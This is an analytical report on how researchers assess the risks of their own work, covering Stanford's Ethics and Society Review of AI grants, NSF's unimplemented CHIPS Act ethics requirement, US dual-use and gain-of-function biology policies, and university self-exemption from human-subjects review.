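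The organisers illustrate the exchange with an AI tool that helps doctors make decisions. The researchers recognise that doctors might rely on it uncritically, so they adopt the principle of "augmenting, not replacing" the doctor's judgment. Panelists might answer that a principle is not enough and ask how the tool's design reflects it. They might add that patients with complex conditions need more of a doctor's attention and could suffer most from overreliance. Redesigning the tool so that doctors must record their own diagnosis before they see the tool's would be a research change, while restating the principle at greater length would only be a wording change.

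### The first-year evaluation

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the panel sent back, at least once, all of the large grants and 29% of the seed grants, which are smaller awards for starting a project. The Stanford Daily puts the number sent back at 16, which implies six large grants and 10 of 35 seed grants. The panel therefore cleared the other 25 without asking for a revision.

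In a survey of researchers who had been through the review, 58% said it had influenced the design of their project (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%). All the respondents said they were willing to submit future projects to it (95% confidence interval 87% to 100%).

These intervals imply that 26 people answered. When all *n* respondents give the same answer, the lower end of the standard exact interval is 0.025^(1/*n*), which rounds to 87% only if *n* is 26 or 27. No whole number of people out of 27 rounds to 58%, but 15 out of 26 does. The main evidence that the ESR changes research is therefore the answers of 15 people who said it did.

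Bernstein had expected researchers to complain about red tape and was surprised that a fairly light process had benefited "the design of half of projects". But the 58% is a share of respondents, and the views of the others are unknown. If each respondent came from a different project, the review is known to have influenced 15 of the 41 projects, or 37%.

Even for those 15, it is hard to say what changed. A researcher who abandoned a dangerous feature could truthfully report that the review influenced the design, but so could one who added a second hospital's records to make the data more representative, which has nothing to do with misuse. The evaluation had no comparison group of teams that skipped the review. The organisers also ran the evaluation, in partnership with the funder, so respondents who hoped for another HAI grant had a reason to answer favourably.

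Researchers' unanimous willingness to go through the ESR again is better evidence that they found it tolerable than that it worked. HAI requires the review for funding, and most first-year projects passed without a revision. Still, the ESR seems to have avoided the resentment that the USENIX ethics section caused.

### Misuse in the later figures

By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals from more than 250 researchers, for grants worth over $67 million. The organisers classify the risks raised in every proposal and in the panel's comments on it. They gave NSF these figures for HAI projects:

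| Risk | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Bias | 80% |
| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
| Worsening of existing inequalities | 60% |
| Loss of privacy | 45% |
| Harm from errors in the tool or model | 34% |
| Exclusion of affected communities from design or use | 26% |
| Mistakes by users | 23% |

Misuse comes up far more often in the ESR than in conference papers. Authors mentioned malicious users in only 14% of the NeurIPS 2021 impact discussions that Liu and colleagues read. The ESR's template and panel probably account for part of the difference, since both prompt researchers to think about misuse. The projects also differ, because HAI funds a lot of applied work in areas such as medicine and education, while many NeurIPS papers are theoretical.

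The organisers also seem to define misuse broadly. In one project, researchers planned an AI tool to diagnose certain cancers, and the discussion turned to insurers that might use it to deny claims. An insurer would need no technical skill to do this and might break no law. Making the tool more accurate would do little to prevent it and might even help the insurer.

Another team proposed an algorithm to predict how toxic new chemicals would be. Such a tool can help chemists avoid harmful substances, but someone else could use it to look for them. The researchers recognised this danger while working through the example risks and mitigations in the ESR template. They promised to publicise the tool's intended uses and to set up oversight of its use.

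The panelists asked for stronger measures because the tool would be so attractive to malicious users. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They voluntarily went back to the ESR for more help, and the ESR began developing a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

This is the clearest case in the organisers' account of a self-assessment template alerting researchers to possible misuse. The panel's reply then kept the team working on the problem after they had written an answer that looked acceptable. But the organisers do not say whether the team built the oversight system, restricted access to the algorithm or altered the research. Their other examples, including the cancer tool, also describe concerns and promises but not how the finished work differed from the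 plan. The organisers chose these cases to persuade NSF that such reviews are worthwhile, so the cases are unlikely to be typical.

### What the panel adds to the statement

The figures on misuse do not separate the risks that researchers spotted themselves from those a panelist had to point out. In the first-year evaluation, however, dual use was among the four issues that panelists raised most often, along with harm to minority groups, the inclusion of diverse stakeholders and the representativeness of data. Researchers must therefore have overlooked dual use, or dealt with it inadequately, in a fair number of statements.

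Teams differed in how well they anticipated the harms their work could cause. According to David Magnus, a bioethicist who helped to found the ESR, a team building wearable robots had thought carefully about the risks to the people who would test them, but had not considered the privacy problems that would arise once people wore the devices outside the laboratory. A team developing a language model to help teachers adapt lessons recognized on its own that a poorly tuned system could leave struggling students further behind.

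According to The Stanford Daily, 67% of the surveyed researchers whom the panel had asked to revise said the process influenced their design. If that figure comes from the same 26 respondents, then about half of those who passed at the first attempt said so too (between 45% and 57%, depending on the size of each group). Writing the statement may have been enough to change their plans, or they may have acted on comments that came with the approval. They may also have counted very small changes. The groups are too small to show whether being asked to revise made any difference.

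HAI could test whether the full review changes more designs than the statement alone by assigning seed grants at random, with half going through the full review and half writing only the statement. With 80 projects in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 20 percentage points in the share of teams that changed their design, but it would probably miss a smaller effect. The ESR reviewed about 160 projects in its first five years, so a trial of this size could take about as long.

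A follow-up of past projects would be cheaper. The ESR has each team's original statement and written commitments, so an investigator could check at the end of the grant which commitments the team had kept, though not what it would have done without the review. Nobody appears to have published a follow-up of this kind, or any later evaluation that goes beyond counting the risks.

### Cost, expertise and goodwill

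Magnus considers scale the biggest challenge, because reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. The 2021–22 panel had seven faculty members and two staff. If nine people can handle 40 proposals a year, 4,000 would take 900 people. Margaret Levi, a political scientist and another founder, also worried about demanding too much of the faculty's time.

To limit the work involved, the panel reads only proposals that HAI already wants to fund. In the first year, it held extra rounds of review for fewer than half of them. The organisers recommend that larger funders add one or two suitable reviewers to each existing merit panel, which they think may take less time than setting up a separate process.

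The European Union has run a comparable system on a much larger scale. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, everyone who applied to Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, filled in an ethics checklist. Two or more independent experts then screened the proposals in line for funding for ethics issues, and the most serious or complex cases went on to a fuller assessment. At the European Research Council, which funds basic research, staff first decided whether proposals that raised no immediate ethics issues needed a full screening. A large funder can therefore manage outside review if it concentrates its experts on the difficult cases, though the staff who sort the proposals may let a dangerous one through.

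Panelists may also lack the knowledge to judge a technical project. A sociologist can ask who might abuse a chemist's algorithm, but may not be able to tell whether the proposed safeguard would stop them. To address this, the ESR mixes disciplines on its panels, which have included computer scientists and specialists in biomedical data and ethics. This helps with common problems such as biased data, but it helped less with the toxicity project, for which neither the panel nor the outside experts the researchers consulted could offer adequate guidance. In such cases a panel can still delay funding while somebody works out what would be safe, but one or two weeks is a short time for that.

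The ESR also depends on the goodwill of people at Stanford. HAI's leaders agreed to attach the condition to their own grants, and researchers who apply to an institute for "human-centered" AI may care more about its social effects than most of their colleagues do. The panelists and applicants work for the same university, which benefits from the research, so a panelist may hesitate to obstruct a colleague's project. Once HAI has released the money, little except their own conscience seems to make researchers keep their promises. In 2021 the organisers were still considering how to help researchers who discover new risks partway through a project.

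The organisers reply that the condition on funding reaches people who would never volunteer for an ethics review. This is an advantage over a voluntary service like the one for security researchers, which closed for lack of interest. The review's cooperative tone may also make researchers more candid. The panel usually responds to a serious risk by asking for a better mitigation, so admitting to such a risk is more likely to delay a grant by a week or two than to prevent it. Some researchers have asked for an ESR review when their projects did not require one.

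This evidence does not show how well the process would work with less sympathetic researchers. In 2021 Levi said the founders were eager to work with other universities and companies, and the ESR has since begun to expand into other areas of engineering at Stanford. But the results the organisers reported to NSF in 2024 still came from HAI's grants, and nobody appears to have published an evaluation of a similar review at another American university.

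### The National Science Foundation's consultation

NSF could have tried the idea on a national scale. It funds research in nearly every field of science and engineering, and one of its grants helped pay for the ESR. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress directed NSF to require funding proposals to include ethical and societal considerations where applicable, and gave it 24 months to revise its instructions to applicants.

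Under this provision, in the *Research ethics* section of the U.S. Code, applicants may describe any readily foreseeable risks to society, including ways others could use the research to cause significant harm, on purpose or by accident. They may also explain how they would mitigate those risks, or they may assert that no such risks are apparent. This last option is much like answering "not applicable" at NeurIPS, except that NSF's director must evaluate what applicants say and can consider it when deciding who gets funding.

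NSF had not changed the instructions by the August 9, 2024 deadline. Eighteen days later, it published its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024), asking the public which risks concerned them and how reviewers should weigh those risks. Respondents wanted more time, so NSF moved the closing date for comments from November 15 to December 13, according to the Consortium of Social Science Associations' *Deadline Extended*.

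The ESR's organisers advised NSF to have applicants discuss possible harms in the "Broader Impacts" section, where they must already explain how their work could benefit society. Reviewers would consider how likely the project was to harm society, whether the team had a plan for detecting harm, and how well qualified the team was to deal with it.

The broader impacts section may be a poor place for a new duty to warn about misuse, because NSF staff find that criterion harder to apply than intellectual merit and usually give it less weight. The National Science Board (2025), which oversees NSF, surveyed the agency's staff about the two criteria they use to judge proposals. Nearly all (96%) found it clear how to assess intellectual merit, but only 53% said the same of broader impacts. Most (61%) gave more weight to intellectual merit, and 5% gave more to broader impacts.

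The Board instead proposed renaming the criterion "Societal Benefits" and encouraging applicants to describe the full range of benefits, such as economic competitiveness and national security. None of its six recommendations mentions harm. Applicants could still discuss risks under the new name, but they would have less reason to think anyone wanted to read about them.

NSF has since revised its rules for applicants several times for other reasons. Its *PAPPG 24-1 Supplement 1* implemented a different section of the same Act, one that restricts funding for universities that have agreements with Confucius Institutes. A second supplement, in force since January 2026, dealt mainly with public access to research results, according to the University of Maine's *National Science Foundation Policy Update*.

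NSF then proposed a complete rewrite of the guide in June 2026. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) lists the most relevant changes for FASEB, a federation of biological societies. They cover publication costs, research security, grant termination, and training in responsible conduct, but not a statement of risks to society. In November, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reported that NSF had received more than 3,000 comments and had dropped its plan to align the guide with grant rules that the White House budget office had proposed but not yet finalised.

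NSF published the revised draft on October 28 and took comments until November 27. In *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026), FASEB thanked the agency for reaffirming its established merit review process. More than two years after Congress's deadline, NSF does not appear to have introduced the required ethics instructions. In the June draft, NSF did address one kind of dangerous research, replacing the term "Dual Use Research of Concern" with "Dangerous Gain of Function" to match an executive order on the safety of biological research. The new term usually refers to experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread.

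## Dual-use screening by life scientists of their own research

For more than a decade, biologists who study certain dangerous pathogens with federal money have had to consider how others could misuse their work. Applicants to NSF do not yet have to say how theirs could be misused. US policy has called the biologists' riskiest work dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, first judges whether the work might qualify. A committee at the university or institute then reviews any work the investigator refers to it.

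The committee may therefore never hear about a project if the investigator does not recognise a danger. Stanford's panel avoids this problem because it reads a statement on every project that HAI wants to fund.

### How the investigator became the first screen

Before 2001, proposals to prevent the use of biology in weapons mostly concerned physical access to pathogens. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, describes how attention turned to published knowledge after that year's terrorist attacks and anthrax letters. An Australian mousepox study had already caused alarm because its results might have helped someone make related viruses, including smallpox, more lethal.

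In 2003 the National Research Council (NRC), which advises the US government on science, listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", including work that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a pathogen spread more easily. The NRC wanted the committees that already reviewed laboratory safety to consider security as well. In 2007 a federal advisory board on biosecurity proposed that investigators make the initial judgment of whether their own work was dual-use research of concern (DURC). The board expected few projects to qualify, so it did not think this would take investigators long.

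The government acted on the proposal only after a controversy over bird flu. In late 2011 two teams submitted papers on how the H5N1 virus might spread between mammals, and the advisory board recommended publishing them without certain details. In March 2012 the board reversed its advice, and the government issued its first DURC policy, which required federal agencies to review the research they funded. A second policy, in 2014, gave duties to universities and other institutions.

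Under the 2014 policy, scientists had to check their projects against a list of 15 pathogens and toxins and a list of seven kinds of experiment (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, 2024). The institution's committee then decided whether a referred project met the definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC). If it did, the committee and the investigator drew up a plan to reduce the risk, for instance by limiting access to materials or changing how the team communicated its results.

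A separate 2017 policy covered enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which are pathogens that could cause a pandemic and that scientists have made more transmissible or more virulent. Agencies had to refer proposals for such work to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) before funding it.

The DURC check was quick because its lists were short, and investigators could easily tell whether their pathogen was one of the 15 listed. But it did not require them to report a dangerous idea that involved an unlisted pathogen.

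### Scientists who changed their work without a rule

Some biologists changed their plans before any federal policy required them to screen their work. The best evidence is the National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences*, which the council conducted with the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2007 and published in 2009.

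Nearly one in six survey respondents had changed their research because they worried that someone might use it for bioterrorism, according to Rappert. Some changes affected whether they did the work at all or whom they did it with, and others affected how they communicated it. The microbiologist Ronald Atlas, whose presentation of the results appears in FAS's *NAS-AAAS Dual-Use Research Survey Results Released*, stressed that these scientists had acted without guidelines or government restrictions.

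The National Academies, of which the NRC is part, invited 10,000 AAAS members to take the survey, and only 1,570 (15.7%) completed it. One in six of those is about 260 people. If none of the other 8,430 had changed anything, the share of all those invited would be under 3%. Scientists who had worried about bioterrorism were probably more likely to reply, so the true figure is probably below one in six, but the survey cannot show how far below. The answers were also self-reported, and someone who left a detail out of a talk could be counted the same as someone who abandoned a project.

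Even the lower figure means that some scientists changed their work voluntarily, so a study that credited the later DURC policies with every precaution would overstate their effect.

Rappert gives a later example of a restriction that researchers initiated themselves. In 2013 a team published its discovery of a new type of botulinum toxin but withheld the genetic sequence because no effective treatment existed. The researchers had consulted several federal agencies and obtained the journal's agreement, and they planned to release the sequence once an antitoxin existed. The first DURC policy was already in force and may have made them more alert to the danger.

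### How seldom anyone flags a project

Formal reviews have found very few concerns. Rappert collected figures on these reviews from journals and from the Wellcome Trust, one of the British funders that added a misuse question to their forms in 2005.

| Who screened | Submissions | Flagged | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals, after 2003 | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | Extra security review |
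| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 manuscripts | 28 | No rejections for dual use |
| Wellcome Trust, to the end of 2006 | – | 3 | No overall concern in any of them |
| Wellcome Trust, 2009 to early 2014 | – | 2 | Both turned down on scientific merit |

That is about one manuscript in 5,300 at the microbiology journals and one in 2,600 at Nature's publisher. Denmark's biosecurity agency had found no DURC publications. Rappert concluded that no formal civilian review since 2003 appeared to have ended with a decision that a project's risks outweighed its benefits. The advisory board came closest with the bird flu papers, but it later changed its mind.

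These rates are not directly comparable with the one in six scientists who reported a change, because they count papers rather than people. If every scientist had published 50 papers, and one in six had altered just one of them, about one paper in 300 would have been different because of worries about bioterrorism. That is still nearly nine times the rate at which Nature's publisher flagged manuscripts. The publisher did not necessarily miss anything. When scientists drop an experiment or remove a troubling detail, editors have less to flag, so successful self-assessment would lower the publisher's rate.

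Many journals did little to screen manuscripts for dual-use research. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey by David Resnik and colleagues of 400 life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% (about 12) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and 5.8% (about nine) had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had never heard the term "dual-use" but had handled manuscripts that turned out to be dual-use.

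### Are dangerous projects rare, or does the screen miss them?

Most life scientists do not work on anything that would interest a terrorist, so low counts are partly to be expected. The definition of DURC is also deliberately narrow. Almost any biological knowledge could help someone do harm, so the advisory board added the words "of concern" to pick out the few projects whose results could do so directly.

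The counts also include judgments by editors and funders, who had less reason than the researchers to overlook a danger, so researchers' self-interest cannot be the whole explanation. According to Rappert, the head of the main US funder of biodefence research reportedly said that in recent decades the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had never decided afterwards that it had been wrong to fund or publish a study. This would be stronger evidence if NIH had routinely reviewed its past decisions.

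Rappert suspects that reviews miss a lot of research that could be misused. The US spent billions of dollars more on biodefence research after 2001, much of it on work likely to raise concern, yet people discussing the danger kept citing the same few experiments. Many scientists were unaware that others might misuse their research, and scientists who have never considered that possibility cannot refer a project for review because of it.

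How reviewers weigh a project may also lead them to approve it. They usually assess one experiment at a time, and the researchers can often point to earlier work that hinted at the result. Reviewers tend to take the benefits of research for granted but want evidence of the risks. Few biologists know what hostile groups want or can do, and *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* notes that predicting misuse would take "extraordinary insight" into such people's minds and plans. Publicity can also affect which studies cause concern. The Australian mousepox researchers have argued that studies before and after theirs also indicated how to make viruses deadlier, but attracted little attention.

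Independent specialists could test whether the screen works by re-examining a random sample of projects that investigators had not referred. They would need to judge each project without knowing the investigator's decision. Researchers have made similar comparisons of decisions to exempt studies from human-subjects review.

The sample would have to be large. If the specialists examined 250 projects and found none that needed referral, the true rate of missed cases could still be as high as 3/250, or about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Among 10,000 unreferred projects, that would be up to 120 missed cases. To rule out a rate as low as the one in 2,600 at Nature's publisher, they would have to examine about 7,900 projects and find no missed cases. A study confined to laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens could be smaller, because the rate there is probably higher.

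Even then, specialists might disagree about what counts as a miss. After months of debate, and with far more information than most committees have, the advisory board split 12 to 6 over one of the bird flu papers. In 2014 Rappert could not find systematic data even on how often formal reviews had identified a concern and what they decided when they did.

### The dispute at Boston University

A researcher may know that a project is sensitive, obtain local approval and still disagree with a funder about whether it needed referral. In October 2022 scientists at Boston University posted a preprint on why the Omicron variant of the coronavirus caused milder disease than earlier variants. A modified virus in their study killed 80% of infected mice, while Omicron killed none. Newspapers reported that the university had created a deadlier strain.

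The university answered that the modified virus was less dangerous than the original coronavirus. Its biosafety committee, which includes local residents, and the city's public health commission had both approved the research. The university also said that it had paid for the experiments itself. The researchers had credited federal grants because the grants had helped pay for tools they used, but in the university's view this did not require them to tell the funder, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID).

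Emily Erbelding, who directed the relevant NIAID division, told the news site STAT that the institute would have wanted to discuss the experiments beforehand. She said the grant applications had not described these experiments, and the team's progress reports had not made clear that they might enhance a pathogen. With that information, NIAID could have considered whether to send the project to HHS under the 2017 policy.

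The 2014 list of 15 agents did not include the coronavirus, so the investigator had no reason to refer the study under the DURC policy. Under the 2017 policy, whether the study needed referral depended partly on whether a grant for tools counted as funding for the experiment. It also depended on which strain the modified virus was compared with. The modified virus was more virulent than Omicron but less virulent than the original strain, so people could honestly disagree about whether the team had "enhanced" anything. More careful self-assessment would not have settled either point.

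A few months later, in January 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) criticised the 2017 policy for similar vagueness. Funding agencies had to refer research if they could "reasonably anticipate" that it would involve an enhanced pathogen, but HHS had set no standard for interpreting this. GAO concluded that agencies might apply the phrase inconsistently and that HHS could not be sure of seeing every project it should. It recommended that HHS develop a standard. An unclear test makes missed referrals more likely, but GAO's criticism does not show how many there were.

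### What biosafety staff and scientists report

Biosafety staff advise investigators and often run the committees, and they are lukewarm about the policies. In March and April 2024, Gillum and colleagues sent a survey to 1,096 people in such roles and received 541 full or partial responses, 520 of them from the US. On a scale from 1 ("not effective at all") to 5 ("extremely effective"), respondents gave the DURC policy an average of 2.80 for reducing risk and the policy on pandemic pathogens an average of 2.65.

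Academic respondents rated the DURC policy's impact on research at 3.00, halfway between "extremely negative" and "extremely positive". This suggests that, in their experience, the policy neither obstructed nor improved research much. Gillum and colleagues did not check these opinions against what happened to particular projects.

Many institutions apparently considered the official lists too short. About half of the academic respondents (93 of 180) said their institution reviewed experiments that the policy did not cover. Such reviews were less common at for-profit companies (12 of 44). They were also less common where one person handled all biosafety and biosecurity work (20%) than where five or more people did (56%).

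Institutions with larger teams were also more likely to report conducting research subject to the DURC policy: 14% of those with one staff member did, compared with 56% of those with five or more. Large research centres do more dangerous work and hire more safety staff, which could explain the whole difference. But larger teams may also be better at recognising DURC, in which case some small institutions are conducting it without knowing. Fifty of the 407 people who answered the question did not know whether their workplace conducted any.

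Scientists mostly accept responsibility for misuse but seldom think about it. In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) surveyed 127 people at a leading American research university in early 2022, all of whom worked in laboratories that manipulated genetic material. Each person said how often a typical scientist in their field should consider a certain type of risk, and how often they considered it themselves. Each answered about only one type, so the group for each risk is very small.

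| Risk | Faculty who met their own standard | Other staff and students who did | Had formal training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 3 of 6 | 4 of 19 | 70% |
| Deliberate misuse of biological material | 1 of 7 | 1 of 24 | 13% |
| Misuse of published results | 4 of 6 | 4 of 22 | 7% |

Among non-faculty respondents, the most common answer was that they had never considered deliberate misuse or the release of dangerous information in connection with their laboratory. Yet 82% of the people asked about deliberate misuse agreed, at least slightly, that considering it was unofficially their responsibility. The figure was 93% for misuse of published results. Do and colleagues found the same gap between accepting responsibility and considering misuse among computer scientists.

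For many of these biologists, never thinking about misuse may be harmless. Most worked with relatively low-risk organisms, and 71 of 91 said their laboratory could do little or no harm even if they were careless. Only four participants worked at the second-highest level of laboratory containment and none at the highest. A survey of scientists who handle dangerous pathogens might give quite different results.

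In *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, Swiss scientists who worked with harmful infectious agents said that biosecurity was already part of how they designed and carried out their research. Participants thought awareness was low in other fields, even among biosafety officers. Investigators may therefore be fairly good at screening work whose danger is obvious but much worse at recognising unexpected dangers, where a committee most needs their help.

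### Questionnaires for researchers

*Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) describes the free online questionnaire of the same name, which the Dutch government's biosecurity office built for scientists who do not know how to assess their own work. Researchers answer 15 questions about the organism they study, the knowledge they expect to produce and the possible consequences of misuse. Each question comes with an explanation and examples from published research. The questions can also prompt concern about work that does not involve dangerous pathogens, such as engineering yeast to produce opiates.

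Users answer each Quickscan question "yes", "no" or "unknown". The more often they answer "yes", the more likely the work has dual-use potential. They may need to revisit an "unknown" as the project develops. If every answer is "no", dual-use potential is unlikely but not ruled out. Anyone who answers "yes" or "unknown" should discuss it with a biorisk adviser, who can assess the work more fully and agree on safeguards. Vennis and colleagues recommend using the Quickscan before a project starts, after any important change or surprising result, and again before publication.

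Using the Quickscan repeatedly during a project could solve the timing problem that weakened the NeurIPS statements, but it is hard to find out whether this leads anyone to choose a safer design. For security reasons, the Quickscan is anonymous and stores answers only on the user's computer, so the biosecurity office cannot see the answers or follow users' projects. Experts checked the questions for relevance and clarity before the launch, but did not test whether answering them changes anyone's research. An institution could find out more by having its advisers record how many researchers consult them after answering "yes" to a question, and what those researchers then change.

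The student competition iGEM, in which teams engineer organisms, collects safety forms from its teams. Teams also need permission to use organisms or genetic parts that are not on an approved list. Investigators could compare these records with what the teams went on to build, and it would be easier to show that a refusal changed a project than that a private questionnaire did. But such a change would be evidence about outside review as much as about self-assessment. One of the sources for the Quickscan was a report on dual use that a student team from Bielefeld wrote for iGEM in 2015.

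### From lists to signed statements

In May 2024 the US government merged its rules on dual-use research of concern and pandemic pathogens into one policy that covered more pathogens and more kinds of experiments. Investigators still made the first assessment of their own research. The policy took effect on May 6, 2025, one day after President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it within 120 days.

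The order also suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function", the term that NSF later adopted in place of DURC. NIH issued notices that May and June to carry out the order, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The government halted 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

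Halting a project is a much larger change than any in the DURC figures, but the government ordered it. The order may have exposed weak screening, or it may have included harmless work, so the 40 cases cannot be counted as 40 dangers that investigators missed. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the suspended antibody research had no direct connection with a pathogen.

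The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, more than ten months late. Investigators, who previously checked a list of pathogens, must now consider whether work with any biological agent could have one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent easier to spread, and whether this could seriously harm society. Federal agencies may not fund research that meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function. They may fund research that could meet it only after a review to make sure that it will not.

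The process for investigators now has several steps:

- Before applying for federal money, the investigator decides whether the project falls under the definitions and attests to the answer in writing.
- If it might, the investigator and an institutional committee of at least five experts analyse its risks and benefits.
- If an agency wants to fund the project, they write a full assessment and a plan that includes any changes to the experiments needed to keep the work within the rules.
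- A single government-wide board reviews these documents, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the agency.

Investigators must also keep reassessing their work after it starts. If it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop immediately and notify the agency and their institution within 24 hours.

An investigator who sees no danger in their research must now sign a statement saying so. The institution must attest that this assessment is correct, and funding agencies must look for risky projects that investigators have missed. Anyone who deliberately signs a false statement may lose federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years. A similar penalty may apply to an investigator who fails to recognise and report dangerous research that emerges unexpectedly.

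The new rules also address Boston University's argument about funding. An institution that receives federal money for life sciences must evaluate all its life-science research and report potentially dangerous gain-of-function work to its main federal funder once a year, even if somebody else paid for it.

The penalties give investigators a reason to refer doubtful projects, but referral can delay a grant by three months or end the project's chance of federal money. UKRI's promise not to penalise such declarations is meant to avoid this conflict. American investigators may choose a safer topic before they apply. That would change what they research, possibly by a lot, but it would not show up in counts of rejected proposals.

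Critics fear that the policy will lead scientists to abandon valuable work. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall told 虎嗅网's source publication that it would have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's definitions are broad enough to impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thought the policy could prove either too lenient or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网.

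Much depends on how officials interpret the policy. Investigators must count an outcome as possible if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which leaves nearly as much room for disagreement as the phrase that GAO criticised in 2023. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, also points out that the policy gives two different descriptions of which institutions must set up a committee.

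The policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance and institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies issue their guidance and the reviews are in place. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) separately proposed a stronger role for the committees that oversee laboratory safety.

The new system could produce better evidence about whether investigators miss dangerous work. Each year the government-wide board may audit up to 25% of the statements in which investigators report no concern. If it chose them at random and published the results, outsiders could estimate how often those statements are wrong, which neither Rappert's counts nor the surveys can show. The board must report publicly each year on its funding recommendations, but the policy doesn't require it to report on the audits.

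## Researchers who exempt themselves from human-subjects review

American researchers who study people can sometimes declare a low-risk study exempt from IRB review, a declaration much like the biologists' new statement of no concern. At some universities, they can start work before anyone else has looked at the study. IRB staff can also judge whether the study is exempt, so this is one of the few kinds of self-assessment whose accuracy can be measured.

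### Who decides that a study is exempt

The Common Rule, the main US policy on protecting human subjects, exempts eight categories of research. They include studies of ordinary teaching methods, surveys and interviews, brief and harmless experiments with adults, and some reuse of existing data. A survey of adults is exempt if it meets at least one of three conditions, which UC Merced's *Self Exemption Determination* (2022) sets out:

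- The researcher records the answers in a way that does not let anyone readily identify the participants.
- Disclosure of the answers would not reasonably expose participants to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation.
- Participants are identifiable, but an IRB has carried out a limited review of how the researcher will protect their privacy.

Researchers with exempt studies still have ethical duties to the people they study, as the University of Oregon's *Exempt Review Changes* reminds them.

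The Common Rule does not specify who decides whether a study is exempt. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of HHS, recommends that investigators not make the decision alone because they have a conflict of interest. An investigator who finds a study exempt avoids the paperwork and the wait for board review. OHRP also worries that investigators don't know the regulations in detail. It already called this advice "long-standing" in an older version of its *Exempt Research Determination Frequently Asked Questions*.

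But the advice is not binding. In HHS's *Exempt Research Determination*, OHRP accepts that a university could let researchers fill in a yes-or-no checklist, file it and begin their research immediately, as long as the procedure leads to correct decisions.

Many universities have been more cautious than the rule requires. *An Assessment of the Human Subjects Protection Review Process for Exempt Research* (Loe, Winkelman and Robertson, 2016) examined the policies of the top 50 research institutions and described a problem of "over-compliance", in which they often put exempt studies through the same process as studies that need review.

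Researchers at the University of California, Irvine can use an online form to exempt certain kinds of study, including many surveys and interviews, from human-subjects review. According to UC Irvine's *The Exempt Self Determination Process at UCI* (2024), the university treats the result as an official IRB confirmation if a sponsor asks. It returns any eligible study that researchers submit to the IRB, so they cannot get a formal second opinion. Researchers sign an assurance that their answers are accurate and that they have discussed the study with their department chair. Staff monitor studies periodically.

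The Merced campus has a similar system. Its written procedure is evidently based partly on Irvine's, because it still contains instructions about disclosing data outside "UCI Health". Merced added a rule that researchers cannot exempt their own studies of self-harm, suicide, illegal behaviour or other sensitive topics.

Other institutions require someone other than the researcher to decide whether a study is exempt. The University of Oregon offers researchers a self-assessment tool, but under its *Exempt Self Assessment Tool Instructions* they may not begin until the compliance office has confirmed the exemption in writing. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, only the IRB chair, an experienced board member or qualified staff may make the decision, under a directive summarised by the department's health service, VHA (2019). Under older VHA guidance, a research committee also had to review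 exempt studies when they began and every year afterwards.

### An invented survey

Suppose a sociologist plans to survey 400 delivery drivers about tiredness. The questionnaire asks how long they sleep and whether they have taken illegal stimulants to stay awake. The sociologist wants to collect email addresses to send the same drivers a second survey six months later.

UC Irvine's *Exempt Self-Determination & UROP* requires the sociologist to check a list of exclusions first. Researchers cannot exempt their own study if, for example, it is funded by the Department of Justice, uses medical records, takes place abroad or specifically recruits children or prisoners. They also cannot exempt it if a team member has a financial interest that the university requires them to disclose. None of these exclusions applies to the drivers' survey.

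The sociologist then has to decide whether the survey meets one of the three conditions. The survey fails the first because the email addresses identify the drivers. It fails the second because a leak could get drivers prosecuted or fired. That leaves the third, for which Irvine requires a limited IRB review.

The sociologist could avoid the review by not collecting email addresses. The survey would then meet the first condition, and work could start as soon as the form was complete. The drivers would be safer, but the sociologist could no longer check whether the same people were still exhausted six months later. At Merced, even the anonymous version would have to go to the IRB because it asks about illegal behaviour. At Oregon, the compliance office would have to confirm the exemption.

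The sociologist could also keep the email addresses and answer, wrongly, that a leak would not harm the drivers. This could be an honest mistake, since a researcher who trusts the university's servers may consider how unlikely a leak is rather than what would happen if there were one. The mistake would not show on a form with only "yes" and "no" boxes, and the university might find it only if it later picked the study for monitoring.

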